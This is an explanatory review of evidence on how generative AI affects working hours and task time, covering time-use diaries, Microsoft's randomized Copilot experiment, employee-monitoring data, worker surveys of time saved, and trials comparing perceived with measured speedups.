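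Over five weekdays, 3.75 hours is 45 minutes a day, slightly less than the 52 minutes that a simple before-and-after comparison of single years would usually detect. When a test is this imprecise, statistically significant results tend to be too large. If the true effect were half an hour a week, only an estimate above about 2.9 hours would be significant, so any significant result in the expected direction would overstate the effect nearly sixfold.

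Results for smaller groups are even less certain. The effect appears larger in the quarter of occupations where generative AI complements the work most, at about 8.9 hours compared with 4.5 for the rest, but the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers also conclude that AI mainly lengthens the days of people who are not already overworked, but their estimate for occupations that averaged at least 45 hours a week comes from only 925 diaries and is consistent with anything from 19 hours fewer to 15 hours more.

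The usual way to check a result like this is to run the same comparison on years when nothing relevant happened, such as 2018 and 2019. If exposed occupations often gain or lose several hours from one year to the next, a gain in 2023 is weak evidence of an AI effect. The paper does not report such a check. Its many robustness checks concern the twenty-year results, where the effect remains when the researchers replace GPT's ratings with an older method of comparing texts, which gives 2.45 hours, and when they leave out weekends or people who were absent from work.

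### How many people used AI at work in 2023

The researchers did not observe whether anyone used AI. If exposure were simply an inaccurate measure of use, the errors would usually make the estimated effect too small, so this alone does not count against the finding. The larger problem is that too few people seem to have used AI in 2023 to produce an effect of this size.

Good figures on AI use at work in 2023 are scarce. The national survey described in Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (2025) has asked about generative AI only since August 2024. In November 2024, 28 percent of respondents had used it at work in the previous month, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF, *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). Suppose that in 2023, 40 percent of workers at the 75th percentile of exposure used AI, and 10 percent at the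 25th. If only users changed their hours, each would have had to work an extra 12.5 hours a week to produce the 3.75-hour gap between the two groups. Leaving out the technology sector probably removes some of the earliest users, which makes the gap even harder to explain.

Estimates of time spent with AI lead to a similar conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025) quotes an estimate by Bick, Blandin and David Deming that generative AI assists 1 to 5 percent of all work hours. In the study's average week of 35.2 hours, that is less than two hours. Even at the upper estimate, the supposed increase in work would be about twice the total time people spent working with AI.

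Jiang and colleagues can reply that AI could affect hours indirectly as well as through the people using it. Employers might raise their expectations, customers might want faster answers, and employees might stay late to learn new tools. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which 33 percent of organizations had adopted generative AI in 2023. But an organization can count as an adopter even if only a few of its staff use the technology, and the indirect effects would have had to reach a large part of the workforce within months.

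The test also can't show which group's hours changed. It measures the gap in hours between more and less exposed occupations, which would widen equally whether office workers worked more or janitors worked less.

### Remote work and the pandemic recovery

The rise in hours could also come from changes in remote work. Jiang and colleagues find that, among the more exposed occupations, those with higher exposure have more scope for working from home. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34 percent of employed people did some work at home on the days they worked in 2022, for an average of 5.4 hours, while people who worked at their workplace averaged 7.9 hours there. Part of that difference comes from people who did both on the same day, but if exposed workers were returning to the office in 2023, their recorded hours could have risen even if AI had no effect.

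The researchers guard against this mainly by comparing people within the same state and the same industry in each year, so a recovery that affected all of retail, or all of Texas, would not distort the result. But a hospital's accountants and its janitors belong to the same industry, and their hours could change differently as the pandemic receded. Allowing for each occupation's scope for remote work before and after 2022 would address this directly. The researchers already use a remote-work score to choose the 65 occupations in the monitoring test, but they don't include it in the ChatGPT test.

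They do test whether the remaining workers took on the tasks of colleagues who had lost their jobs. Over the twenty years, employment in more exposed occupations did not change detectably and involuntary departures did not increase, so downsizing is an unlikely cause of the long-run pattern. These results do not show whether companies direct their AI research toward occupations where demand, and therefore hours, are already growing.

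### Later diaries and other data

The 2024 and 2025 diaries are now public, but no published study appears to have matched them to AI exposure, so nobody knows whether they support the result. The published averages can't show this, because longer hours in some occupations could offset shorter hours in others. Full-time workers averaged 8.4 hours on the weekdays they worked in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *87 percent of full-time employed people worked on an average weekday* (2025), and 8.5 in 2025. The agency also publishes hours by occupation, but its groups are so broad that lawyers and nurses are in the same one.

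Remote work would also make the later years harder to interpret. In the 2024 diaries, men were 5 percent less likely to work from home than the year before. Sarah Flood, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Marketplace (*Americans are spending more time at home, BLS report shows*, 2025) that a return to the office in technology and finance could be the reason.

Data from sources other than diaries mostly link AI to shorter working hours. In the CPS, hours in more exposed occupations fell relative to those in less exposed ones between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey that relies on recall, found that AI users in professional occupations reported working about 2.8 percent less because of AI, with larger savings in more exposed occupations. This reported cut in total hours is hard to reconcile with the longer week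 in the diaries.

Evidence on leisure is mixed as well. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from home devices between 2021 and 2024. They found that households that adopted generative AI did substantially more leisure browsing, while their time on productive tasks online stayed the same. The records don't include work at the office or leisure away from a screen, so the extra browsing might have replaced either. Still, the increase suggests that adopters had some time to spare.

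There is even less evidence from outside the United States. *The Twenty-four Hour Economy or Rolled-up Sidewalks* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 2026) compares when people work in the US, France and Britain, but it doesn't study AI, and its French data end in 2010 and its British data in 2015.

Existing diaries allow a better test. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured how much workers in each occupation use generative AI and found that exposure scores explain only part of that use. Researchers could replace exposure scores with those figures, include the 2024 and 2025 diaries, allow for remote work, and run the same comparison on earlier years as a check. But comparing 2022 with the following three years would reduce the margin of error by less than a fifth, so a true effect of half an hour a week would still be too small to detect.

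## What can task diaries show about how work changes inside a job?

AI can change the mix of tasks in a job while hours stay the same, so researchers need a record of each task. They can ask workers to keep a diary, interview them about their day, observe them, or collect time stamps from their computers.

### Five ways to record a working day

In an end-of-day diary, workers list the day's tasks in order, with a start time and duration for each. Because they write from memory, they tend to forget short tasks and round the length of long ones to the nearest quarter or half hour. Someone who asked a chatbot for help eleven times might record it once or not at all.

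Task diaries can reveal differences between people in the same job that a question about weekly hours would miss. The economists Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and Raffaella Sadun collected a week of diaries for each of 1,114 chief executives in six countries for *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020). Interviewers phoned the executive or an assistant every day and noted each activity of at least 15 minutes and who took part. An algorithm found two broad patterns. Some executives spent more time in meetings with senior colleagues from several parts of the firm, and others in one-to-one meetings with people closer to production. Firms whose chief executives favored the senior meetings performed better, although a new chief executive took about three years to make a difference. A 15-minute minimum would exclude most exchanges with an AI system, so a diary meant to track AI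 needs to record shorter activities.

Researchers can also send prompts to workers' phones at random moments, asking what they are doing. The answers depend little on memory, and the share of answers that name an activity estimates the share of time spent on it. If 100 workers each answer eight prompts a day for five days, and 5 percent of the 4,000 answers are that they are checking AI output, then checking takes an estimated 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. The margin of error is about 3 minutes either way, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A single worker would report checking in only about two of 40 answers. The main error arises because people ignore prompts when they are in a meeting or with a client, which makes those activities look rarer than they are. The method also can't link a particular check to the draft it concerned.

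To reconstruct the previous day, people divide it into episodes and answer questions about each. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues used this method in a 2004 study of 909 employed women in Texas, mainly to learn how they felt during each episode. The ATUS interview is a shorter version. By the next morning, though, short steps have merged in memory, so someone who alternated between drafting, prompting and checking for two hours is likely to remember only writing a report.

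An observer with a stopwatch can separate those steps. In a 2016 study by the physician Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent about 27 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work. Because the observers covered only the office day, 21 of the doctors also kept diaries of their evenings. Observation is expensive, and people may work differently with a stranger in the room.

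Software activity records act as an automatic diary, but researchers need rules for turning time stamps into minutes, and their choice of rule can greatly affect the results.

| Design | Effort for the worker | Typical sample |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-day diary | 10 to 20 minutes a day | Dozens to about a thousand people, for a week or two |
| Random prompts | Under a minute, several times a day | About a hundred people, for a week or two |
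| Reconstruction of the previous day | Up to an hour or so, once | Hundreds or thousands of people, one day each |
| Observer with a stopwatch | None, apart from having an observer there | Dozens of people, for a few days |
| Software activity records | None | Thousands of people, for months |

### Microsoft's Copilot experiment

The best evidence from software records comes from a randomized experiment that Microsoft ran on its own product. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot. This AI assistant works inside programs they already used, including Outlook for email, Teams for video meetings and Word for documents.

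Copilot was new, and each firm could buy at most 300 licenses. Microsoft's marketing team recruited firms that agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random. Each firm chose at least twice as many workers as it had licenses for the experiment, then gave licenses to a random subset of them. The firms started between September 2023 and April 2024. Microsoft collected records from May 2023 until up to 24 weeks after each firm started, so the researchers could compare changes among workers with licenses to changes among colleagues at the same firm without them.

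Using Copilot was voluntary. The typical worker with a license used it in 39 percent of weeks, and one in ten never used it. Average use ranged from 6 percent of weeks at one firm to 75 percent at another.

| Weekly average per worker | Before Copilot | Change for everyone offered it | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, total | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours |
| Email outside usual working hours | 2.19 hours | −0.30 hours | −0.83 hours |
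| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Teams meetings | 5.22 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Working in Word | 1.63 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Documents finished | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Time from starting to finishing a document | 187 hours | no clear change | no clear change |
| Same, for documents with several editors | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |

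The published margin of error for email implies that the experiment could usually detect a change of about half an hour a week, or 6 minutes a weekday, compared with 52 minutes for two years of the ATUS. It could detect smaller changes because researchers had dozens of weeks of data on each person and could subtract that person's usual habits.

The estimate that regular users saved 3.56 hours is less certain. Dillon and colleagues define regular users as people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Comparing them directly with everyone else could mislead, since people who take up a new tool may differ in other ways. The researchers therefore divide the effect of being offered Copilot by the share of workers whom the offer turned into regular users, about 36 percent based on their figures. This method assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they did save some time, the calculation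 credits it to the regular users and overstates their saving. Spread over everyone who tried Copilot at least once, the saving would be about 1.4 hours each. The November 2025 revision of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports that the 80 percent of license holders who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the experiment.

The size of the saving also depends on what counts as email time. Microsoft's software starts an email session when a worker opens a message and ends it only after 15 minutes without opening another. If a worker reads a message at 10:00, works on a spreadsheet and opens another message at 10:12, the software records 12 minutes of email. If Copilot's summary lets her skip the second message, her recorded email time falls by 12 minutes, although she spent them on the spreadsheet. Regular users did open about 21 fewer messages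 a week, out of roughly 158. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), used a narrower measure and found that users spent only half an hour less reading email each week.

The researchers measured how long documents took in calendar time, including nights and weekends, from the first edit until workers had made 90 percent of all edits. Shared documents took 12 days on average, and workers with Copilot finished them almost two days sooner. That may mean less waiting for colleagues rather than less work. Workers with Copilot did not finish single-author documents faster. Only 2,525 of the workers used Word enough to be included in these comparisons, so the researchers could have missed smaller effects.

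The experiment offers indirect evidence on whether people's tasks changed. Workers with Copilot answered as many emails, spent as long in meetings and finished about as many documents as before, so Dillon and colleagues conclude that they did the same job with less time on email. They suggest that people can change their own inbox habits alone, but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings or divide up work differently. The median worker had only one close coworker with a Copilot license, so the results can't show what happens when a whole department uses AI. They also date from 2023 and 2024, before today's much more capable systems.

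The records also don't show where the saved time went. Even if the small increases in Word and Teams were real, they would account for only about 11 of the 77 minutes that the average license holder saved each week. Dillon and colleagues report that workers gained 1.4 hours of "concentration time", but they define this as any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email, which would include time on the phone or at lunch. Microsoft removed the content of all messages and documents for privacy, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people wrote different things.

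### ActivTrak's longer workdays

Activity records can be very misleading about AI's effects without random assignment. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' activity and measuring how AI affects their work, published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). According to Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the analysis covered 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April 1 and September 25, 2026. AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, and non-users' averaged 7.6.

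These figures measure the span from the first computer activity of the day to the last, including breaks. A longer span may not contain more work. If somebody stops at 4 p.m. to collect a child and answers two messages at 8 p.m., the span includes the four hours in between.

The comparison doesn't show that AI lengthened anyone's day. People with heavy workloads have more reason to try AI, and managers may both work longer and get AI tools sooner. ActivTrak's categories could also produce a difference in hours by themselves, because they depend on total daily minutes of AI use. ActivTrak counts someone as a heavy user if they spend more than 45 minutes a day with AI tools, over at least five sessions, and as a regular user if they spend 10 to 45 minutes. Suppose everybody used AI for exactly 5 minutes an hour and it had no effect on hours. Someone with a 7.6-hour day would reach 38 minutes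 and count as a regular user, while someone with a 9.1-hour day would reach 45.5 minutes and could count as a heavy one. Heavy users would then have longer days only because people who work longer have more time to pass the 45-minute threshold.

ActivTrak also reports that heavy AI users switched between applications 15 percent more often than non-users. This is partly because opening a chatbot in a browser itself counts as a switch. People whose AI tools were inside their main program switched 0.6 times an hour, compared with at least 1.7 for those who used AI in a browser.

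The company's other publications report varying results. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), a March report on 163,638 employees, found that the average workday shrank by 2 percent as AI use spread. An undated ActivTrak post attributes shorter workdays to deep use of AI and gives an average span of 7 hours 5 minutes for one group of advanced users, less than the October figure for people who don't use AI. The figures cover different groups and periods, so they need not contradict each other, but the result depends heavily on whom the company compares.

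Following the same people before and after they start using AI is better than comparing different people, but it isn't enough to show what AI caused. Fortune (2026) described an ActivTrak comparison of this kind, in which 10,584 workers spent 104 percent more time on email and 145 percent more on messaging after they began using AI. In Microsoft's experiment, which compared license holders with colleagues who had no license, email time fell. A 104 percent increase from the 11.7 hours a week that Microsoft measured would mean workers spent nearly 24 hours a week on email. More likely, many people took up AI when their jobs were growing, or the software recorded their work differently over time.

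### Work that used to go to a colleague

Records like Microsoft's and ActivTrak's cover AI users' own time, so, like the paralegal's diary, they miss any reduction in a colleague's hours. Suppose the paralegal used to spend 15 minutes briefing her junior colleague and 30 minutes checking the drafts, which took the colleague three hours to write. Now she spends 15 minutes instructing the AI system and 40 minutes checking its drafts. Her diary shows 10 more minutes of work but not the three hours of drafting that the firm no longer needs from her colleague.

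A direct question can detect when AI takes over work that people used to delegate to others. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults conducted with the polling company Ipsos from July 10 to 19. For each of ten common tasks from O\*NET, such as analyzing data, reading work documents and maintaining records, workers said whether AI now handles all or nearly all of something that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. One in five said this had happened with at least one task. The most common was analyzing data, at 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7 percent.

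The question works because it is addressed to the person who used to assign the work, who knows where it went before and where it goes now. The paralegal could answer yes even if her own hours had not changed.

The question doesn't measure how much work moved. A respondent who no longer sends a colleague one spreadsheet a month counts the same as one who has stopped hiring a freelancer for three days a week. Because the wording includes the respondent's team, five teammates who all relied on one analyst could each say yes about the same lost work. The coworker may have moved on to other tasks, and Epoch AI notes that replacing someone on a task need not mean replacing the person. There is also no question about work that AI has created for colleagues, such as correcting someone else's AI-written report.

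Other answers in Epoch AI's survey suggest that this last effect could matter. Workers used two-thirds of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5 percent. Roughly one in six tasks done with AI took longer than before. A survey answer can't show whether the extra time went into instructing the AI, repairing its output or doing the task more thoroughly.

### A minimal task diary

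A diary that could answer those questions would need few entries, provided they separate the steps that AI changes. Bick and colleagues have a useful way to begin. They ask for a worker's occupation, show the ten most important tasks for it in O\*NET, and ask which of them the person regularly does and which they do with AI. A diary could use the same list, so that nobody has to invent names for tasks. For each spell of work, the worker would then record:

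- the task, and a label for the document or other product
- the step: drafting, prompting, checking or correcting, with "other" for everything else
- the start and end times, and whether they fell in paid hours
- who did this step a year ago: the same person, a colleague, a contractor or nobody

Prompting covers writing instructions and waiting for an answer. Checking means reading to see whether something is right, and correcting means changing it. Researchers would calculate the time AI saved from the recorded minutes instead of asking workers to estimate it, because people can badly misjudge it.

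Without AI, a hypothetical document takes a worker and a colleague a combined 160 minutes. The table shows three possible results when AI writes the first draft.

| Minutes per document | Without AI | Time saved | Time moved to other steps | Time moved to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 120 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prompting | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Checking | 15 | 30 | 55 | 5 |
| Correcting | 15 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
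| **Worker's total** | **150** | **85** | **150** | **45** |
| Colleague's checking and correcting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 115 |
| **Total for both** | **160** | **95** | **160** | **160** |

Drafting time falls by 100 minutes in every case, so a diary that recorded only drafting would show the same saving each time. A diary with all four steps shows a saving of 65 minutes where AI helps and none where checking and correcting cancel the gain. But where the worker passes on a poor draft, her diary shows the largest saving, 105 minutes, although no time has been saved. Only the colleague's diary shows that the work has moved, so researchers should recruit whole teams and match their entries using the document labels. The labels also let researchers count repair time toward the original document when a mistake turns up a week later.

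Such a study could be small. If the total time per document has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the formula used for the ATUS, rearranged, gives the number of documents needed in each group:

documents needed = 2 × (2.8 × 60 ÷ 65)² ≈ 14

Fourteen documents with AI and fourteen without would usually be enough to detect the 65-minute saving. Detecting a 15-minute saving would take about 250 of each, and more if each worker contributes many documents, since one person's documents resemble one another. Even so, a few dozen workers could supply them in a couple of weeks. A task diary needs far fewer people than the ATUS because it measures only the work that AI might affect.

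This calculation assumes that the two sets of documents are alike. If workers choose when to use AI, they will use it on the documents where they expect it to help, and the comparison will overstate its benefit. Researchers could randomly choose which documents or days allow AI, much as Microsoft randomly assigned licenses. Some offices will refuse to ban AI on certain days, and for them the next best baseline is a diary from before the tool arrived.

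The diary still needs to cover the rest of the day, even if only as "other", to show where the saved time goes. If the worker spends the 65 saved minutes on a second document, the diary will show more output in the same hours, and if the worker goes home early, it will show a shorter day. Making 25 entries at 20 seconds each would take a little over 8 minutes, about as much as workers say AI saves them on an average day. That won't distort a comparison if everyone keeps the diary, but it limits how long people will be willing to keep one.

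### Privacy and being watched

A task diary may reveal a client's name, a slow afternoon, or AI use that the employer has forbidden. Workers who think their manager will read it have good reason to leave those things out, and anyone who fears that AI will take their job may exaggerate how much correcting it needs. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the diaries themselves, giving employers only group averages, and collecting categories instead of documents. These protections also limit what researchers can learn. Dillon and colleagues protected privacy by never seeing what anyone wrote, so they couldn't judge whether the emails people wrote faster were any good.

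Automatic records avoid exaggeration, but workers can still react to them, for instance by staying logged in longer or moving work to a personal phone. They may also work more, as Jiang and colleagues argue. If so, monitoring could be affecting hours at all 467 companies in ActivTrak's analysis, even for people who don't use AI, and those hours may be a poor guide to workplaces without monitoring software. Microsoft's experiment recorded the activity of workers with and without Copilot in the same way, so a reaction to being recorded would cancel out of the comparison if it was the same in both groups.

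## How reliable are workers' own estimates of the time AI saves?

Few workers keep task diaries, so most figures for the time AI saves come from asking people to estimate it. The best-known American figure, about 2 percent of all work hours, comes from a recall question that thousands of people answer every quarter. Such estimates can be unreliable because people have to imagine how long their week's work would have taken without AI. In one well-known experiment, people believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

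### The standard question

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, describe the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which they run online among Americans aged 18 to 64. It copies much of the wording of the CPS, so the researchers can check their sample against the official one. Respondents say how many hours they worked last week and whether they used generative AI for their job. Those who did then imagine the same week without it and answer the question "How many additional hours of work would you have needed" to get the same amount done. The answers are ranges, which run from less than one additional hour to more than four, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. (FRED is the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

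The researchers turn the answers into a national figure with a simple ratio:

share of hours saved = hours saved by AI users ÷ hours worked by everyone

People who did not use AI count as having saved nothing. Suppose that 100 employees each worked 40 hours, and that 39 of them used AI and saved 2.2 hours on average:

share of hours saved = (39 × 2.2) ÷ (100 × 40) = 86 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 2.1 percent

In November 2024, AI users reported saving an average of 5.4 percent of their work hours, a realistic figure that equals 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

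Workers find it hard to estimate how much time AI saves them because they have to imagine what they would have done without it. A paralegal who never used to write drafts herself could truthfully say that AI saves her less than an hour, or three hours if she imagines writing them. Asking about time saved also assumes that workers would have done the same work without AI. Someone who used AI to build a chart that she would otherwise have skipped may still count the hours it would have taken by hand.

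### What the series shows since 2024

According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used it grew from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share of work hours saved grew from about 1.6 to 2.2 percent.

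| Quarter | Share of all work hours saved | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.4% | 34 minutes |
| Q1 2025 | 1.6% | 39 minutes |
| Q2 2025 | 1.8% | 43 minutes |
| Q3 2025 | 1.7% | 42 minutes |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0% | 48 minutes |
| Q1 2026 | 2.2% | 52 minutes |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% | 52 minutes |

Sampling error is a minor problem here. The 2024 surveys each reached about 3,700 employed people. If the share of hours saved has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across all workers, the formula used for the ATUS gives a smallest detectable change of about a quarter of a percentage point, or 6 minutes a week. The dip in the third quarter of 2025 is too small to distinguish from sampling error, but the rise in reported time savings over the whole period is much larger than chance would produce.

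Nearly all of the increase comes from more people using AI. Dividing 2.17 percent by 39.2 percent gives an average saving of about 5.5 percent per user in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.4 percent in November 2024. AI systems improved greatly over that period, so it is surprising that the average estimate barely moved. New users may have less to gain than early ones did, which would hold the average down, or people may give much the same answer however good the tool is.

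Question order also affects the results. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) carries a notice that the researchers revised their 2024 results after changing the question order. The original paper put weekly use of generative AI at work at 23 percent in August and November 2024, while the current series gives 28.2 percent for the third quarter of 2024. If the reordering explains most of that gap, it changed the figure by about half as much as the next two years of growth did.

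### Why other surveys give different figures

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports on a March 2026 survey that asked a very similar question. Of the people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 25 percent said it had saved them less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four, and 15 percent more than four. Another 10 percent said it had saved no time, and 3 percent said the work had taken longer. The RPS ranges don't include those last two answers, so people in these groups would presumably choose "less than one hour" and be counted as having saved a little time.

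The Census Bureau does not convert its answers into a share of all hours, but a rough conversion is possible. If we use the middle of each range, five hours for the top range, and an hour lost for people whom AI slowed down, the average user saved 1.8 hours. About 39 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week, so the saving across all workers is 1.8 percent of a 40-hour week, close to the RPS figure. This agreement is reassuring about the sampling, since the two surveys recruit people separately. It is weak evidence that the answers are right, because both groups had to make the same difficult estimate of how long their work would have taken without AI.

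Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, report much larger savings. Their Northeastern University survey reached 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Nine percent said it saved them eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

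That concentration implies a minimum for the national saving. The 8 percent of workers who accounted for half of the hours saved each reported saving at least eight hours, which averages to at least 0.64 hours per worker across the whole sample. The total saving was therefore at least 1.28 hours per worker, or about 3 percent of a 40-hour week.

A few very large answers explain much of the difference from the RPS, which puts everyone who saved more than four hours in one range. In November 2024 about a fifth of AI users chose that top range. Counting them as saving four hours each, and the lowest group as saving half an hour, gives an average of 2.1 hours, close to the published 2.2. If the top group had saved ten hours each, the average would have been 3.3.

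The large answers could be accurate, since AI can now complete some tasks that used to take a day, but they are also the ones that a careless respondent would affect most. If the 9 percent who gave the largest answers in the Northeastern survey had each claimed half as much, the total would have fallen by more than a quarter. The sample also adds some uncertainty. The researchers matched people who take online surveys to the population by age, education and similar traits, but such people may use AI more than others of the same age and education. The RPS also recruits from an online panel.

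In South Korea, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a study by two Bank of Korea economists, used a different method, asking 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 to list their main tasks and then say how AI had changed the time each one took. People who had used AI in the previous week reported working 3.8 percent less because of it. Across all workers the saving was 1.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in the RPS that quarter. Asking about each task gives people something concrete to remember and lets them report that AI made a task slower. About half of the users reported almost no change, while some reported savings of more than 20 percent. On average, a single task accounted for about 70 percent of a user's saving.

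| Survey | When | Workers who used AI | Share of all work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey | Second quarter of 2026 | 39% in the previous week | 2.2% |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | About 39% in the previous week | About 1.8%, calculated from the ranges |
| Northeastern University | June to August 2026 | 45% at least monthly | At least 3%, calculated from the largest answers |
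| Bank of Korea | May and June 2025 | 37% in the previous week | 1.4% |

Gallup asked about the direction of change, which people can probably judge more easily than its size, but the answers can't be added up into hours. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. This resembles the Microsoft experiment, where time spent on email fell and time in meetings stayed the same. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also finds that the benefits are concentrated in individual tasks rather than in the wider organization.

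### Where the saved time goes

The Bank of Korea economists also asked users how their output compared with before they had AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. They conclude that workers mostly take the saved time as on-the-job leisure, meaning breaks and idle time during working hours. Among users, this leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work.

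The correlation between time saved and extra output is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A worker who gets faster can finish sooner or produce more, and doing one leaves less room for the other. If some workers finished sooner and others produced more, time saved and extra output could be unrelated even though AI had made both groups more productive. Some of the answers about output are also hard to believe. 36 percent of users said their output had fallen, and many of them explained that they were not yet used to the tools. The rise in leisure on the job is more direct evidence, though it too comes from workers' own estimates.

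American employers may be absorbing more of the gain. Lazer and colleagues found that 66 percent of workers in workplaces where almost everyone uses AI say their employer has expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people use it. But busier workplaces may adopt AI sooner, so AI may not have caused the difference.

The RPS question does not cover what people did with the hours they saved. Bick and colleagues estimate that the time saved in late 2024 could raise productivity across the economy by 1.1 percent, but only if workers spend all of it producing more.

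### Felt time and measured time

The main reason to doubt workers' estimates is a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. From February to June of that year, 16 experienced developers of open-source software worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. After doing the work, they estimated that it had saved them 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

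The slowdown was measured with tools that have since changed greatly, and its size was uncertain even then. METR's margin of error ran from 2 to 39 percent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent, depending on how he defined the average effect, and 34 percent without correcting for a chance difference between the two sets of tasks. METR (2025) considered the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust.

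Lijo also calculated that AI had sped up somewhere between 3 and 82 percent of the 246 tasks. The range is so wide because the developers did each task only once, either with AI or without, so nobody can know how long the same task would have taken the other way. A randomized trial can estimate the average effect across many tasks but not the effect on a single task, which is what workers have to estimate when they answer the standard survey question.

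Workers can also underestimate the time AI saves. In an earlier trial, freelance programmers who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a standard exercise 56 percent faster than those without it, but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. The exercise was short and self-contained, whereas METR's developers were working in large projects that they already knew better than the AI did.

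| Study | What people believed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developers, early 2025 | 20% less time | 19% more time |
| Freelance programmers with GitHub Copilot | 35% gain | 56% faster |
| Small everyday tasks, 2026 (a forecast) | 56 seconds saved | 7.5 seconds saved |

Participants' estimates of the time AI saved differed much less between the two programming trials than the measured results did. People may start from a general idea that AI saves a fair amount of time and adjust it only a little for what happened. Two trials are too few to establish this, but it would also explain why the average RPS user reports the same saving as in 2024.

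The last row comes from *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and the researchers timed another group doing them. Without AI, the predicted time of 99 seconds was close to the measured time of 94. With AI, the predicted time was 43 seconds and the measured time was 86. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds, longer than the time predicted for the whole task.

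Participants seem to have confused ease with speed. They rated mental effort at 2.4 on a seven-point scale without AI and 1.7 with it, but the 7.5 seconds they saved with AI was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people, also found less effort with AI but no difference in time. Experience did not correct the mistake. In Yu and colleagues' third experiment, people who had done two tasks with AI were more likely than people who had worked alone to think that AI would be faster on the next ones.

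These tasks took a minute or two, so prompting took up an unusually large share of the time. When AI writes a ten-page report, prompting takes up very little of it, although checking still takes a meaningful amount. The people who made the predictions also hadn't just done the task, whereas survey respondents are looking back on their own week. But METR's developers were looking back too, and they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

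Workers' perceptions matched measured gains more closely in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomized trial in which designers and product managers edited the design of a social media app. The AI group took 20 percent less time and rated the work 16 percent easier, but the time comparison excluded anyone who didn't finish, and a rating of ease is not an estimate of time saved. Product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one.

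Bick and colleagues check their estimates against several randomized experiments. Their figures imply that AI makes an hour of work 33 percent more productive, close to the experiments' average of 27 percent. However, the 33 percent depends on how many hours people spent using AI, and the late 2024 survey could only narrow this to between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of all work hours. At 1.3 percent, an hour with AI would have saved more than an hour of work, and at 5.4 percent, about 16 minutes. The experimental results fall within that range, but so would almost any plausible result.

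Even a correct estimate of the time saved would leave out mistakes. RPS respondents are asked to imagine doing the same amount of work, not work of the same quality. Lijo proposes reading the time saved alongside the number of additional errors that get through, and calculating the cost per error at which AI stops being worthwhile. If AI saves 60 minutes per document and lets through one more error in every ten documents, it saves time overall as long as an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

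### METR's later trial and survey

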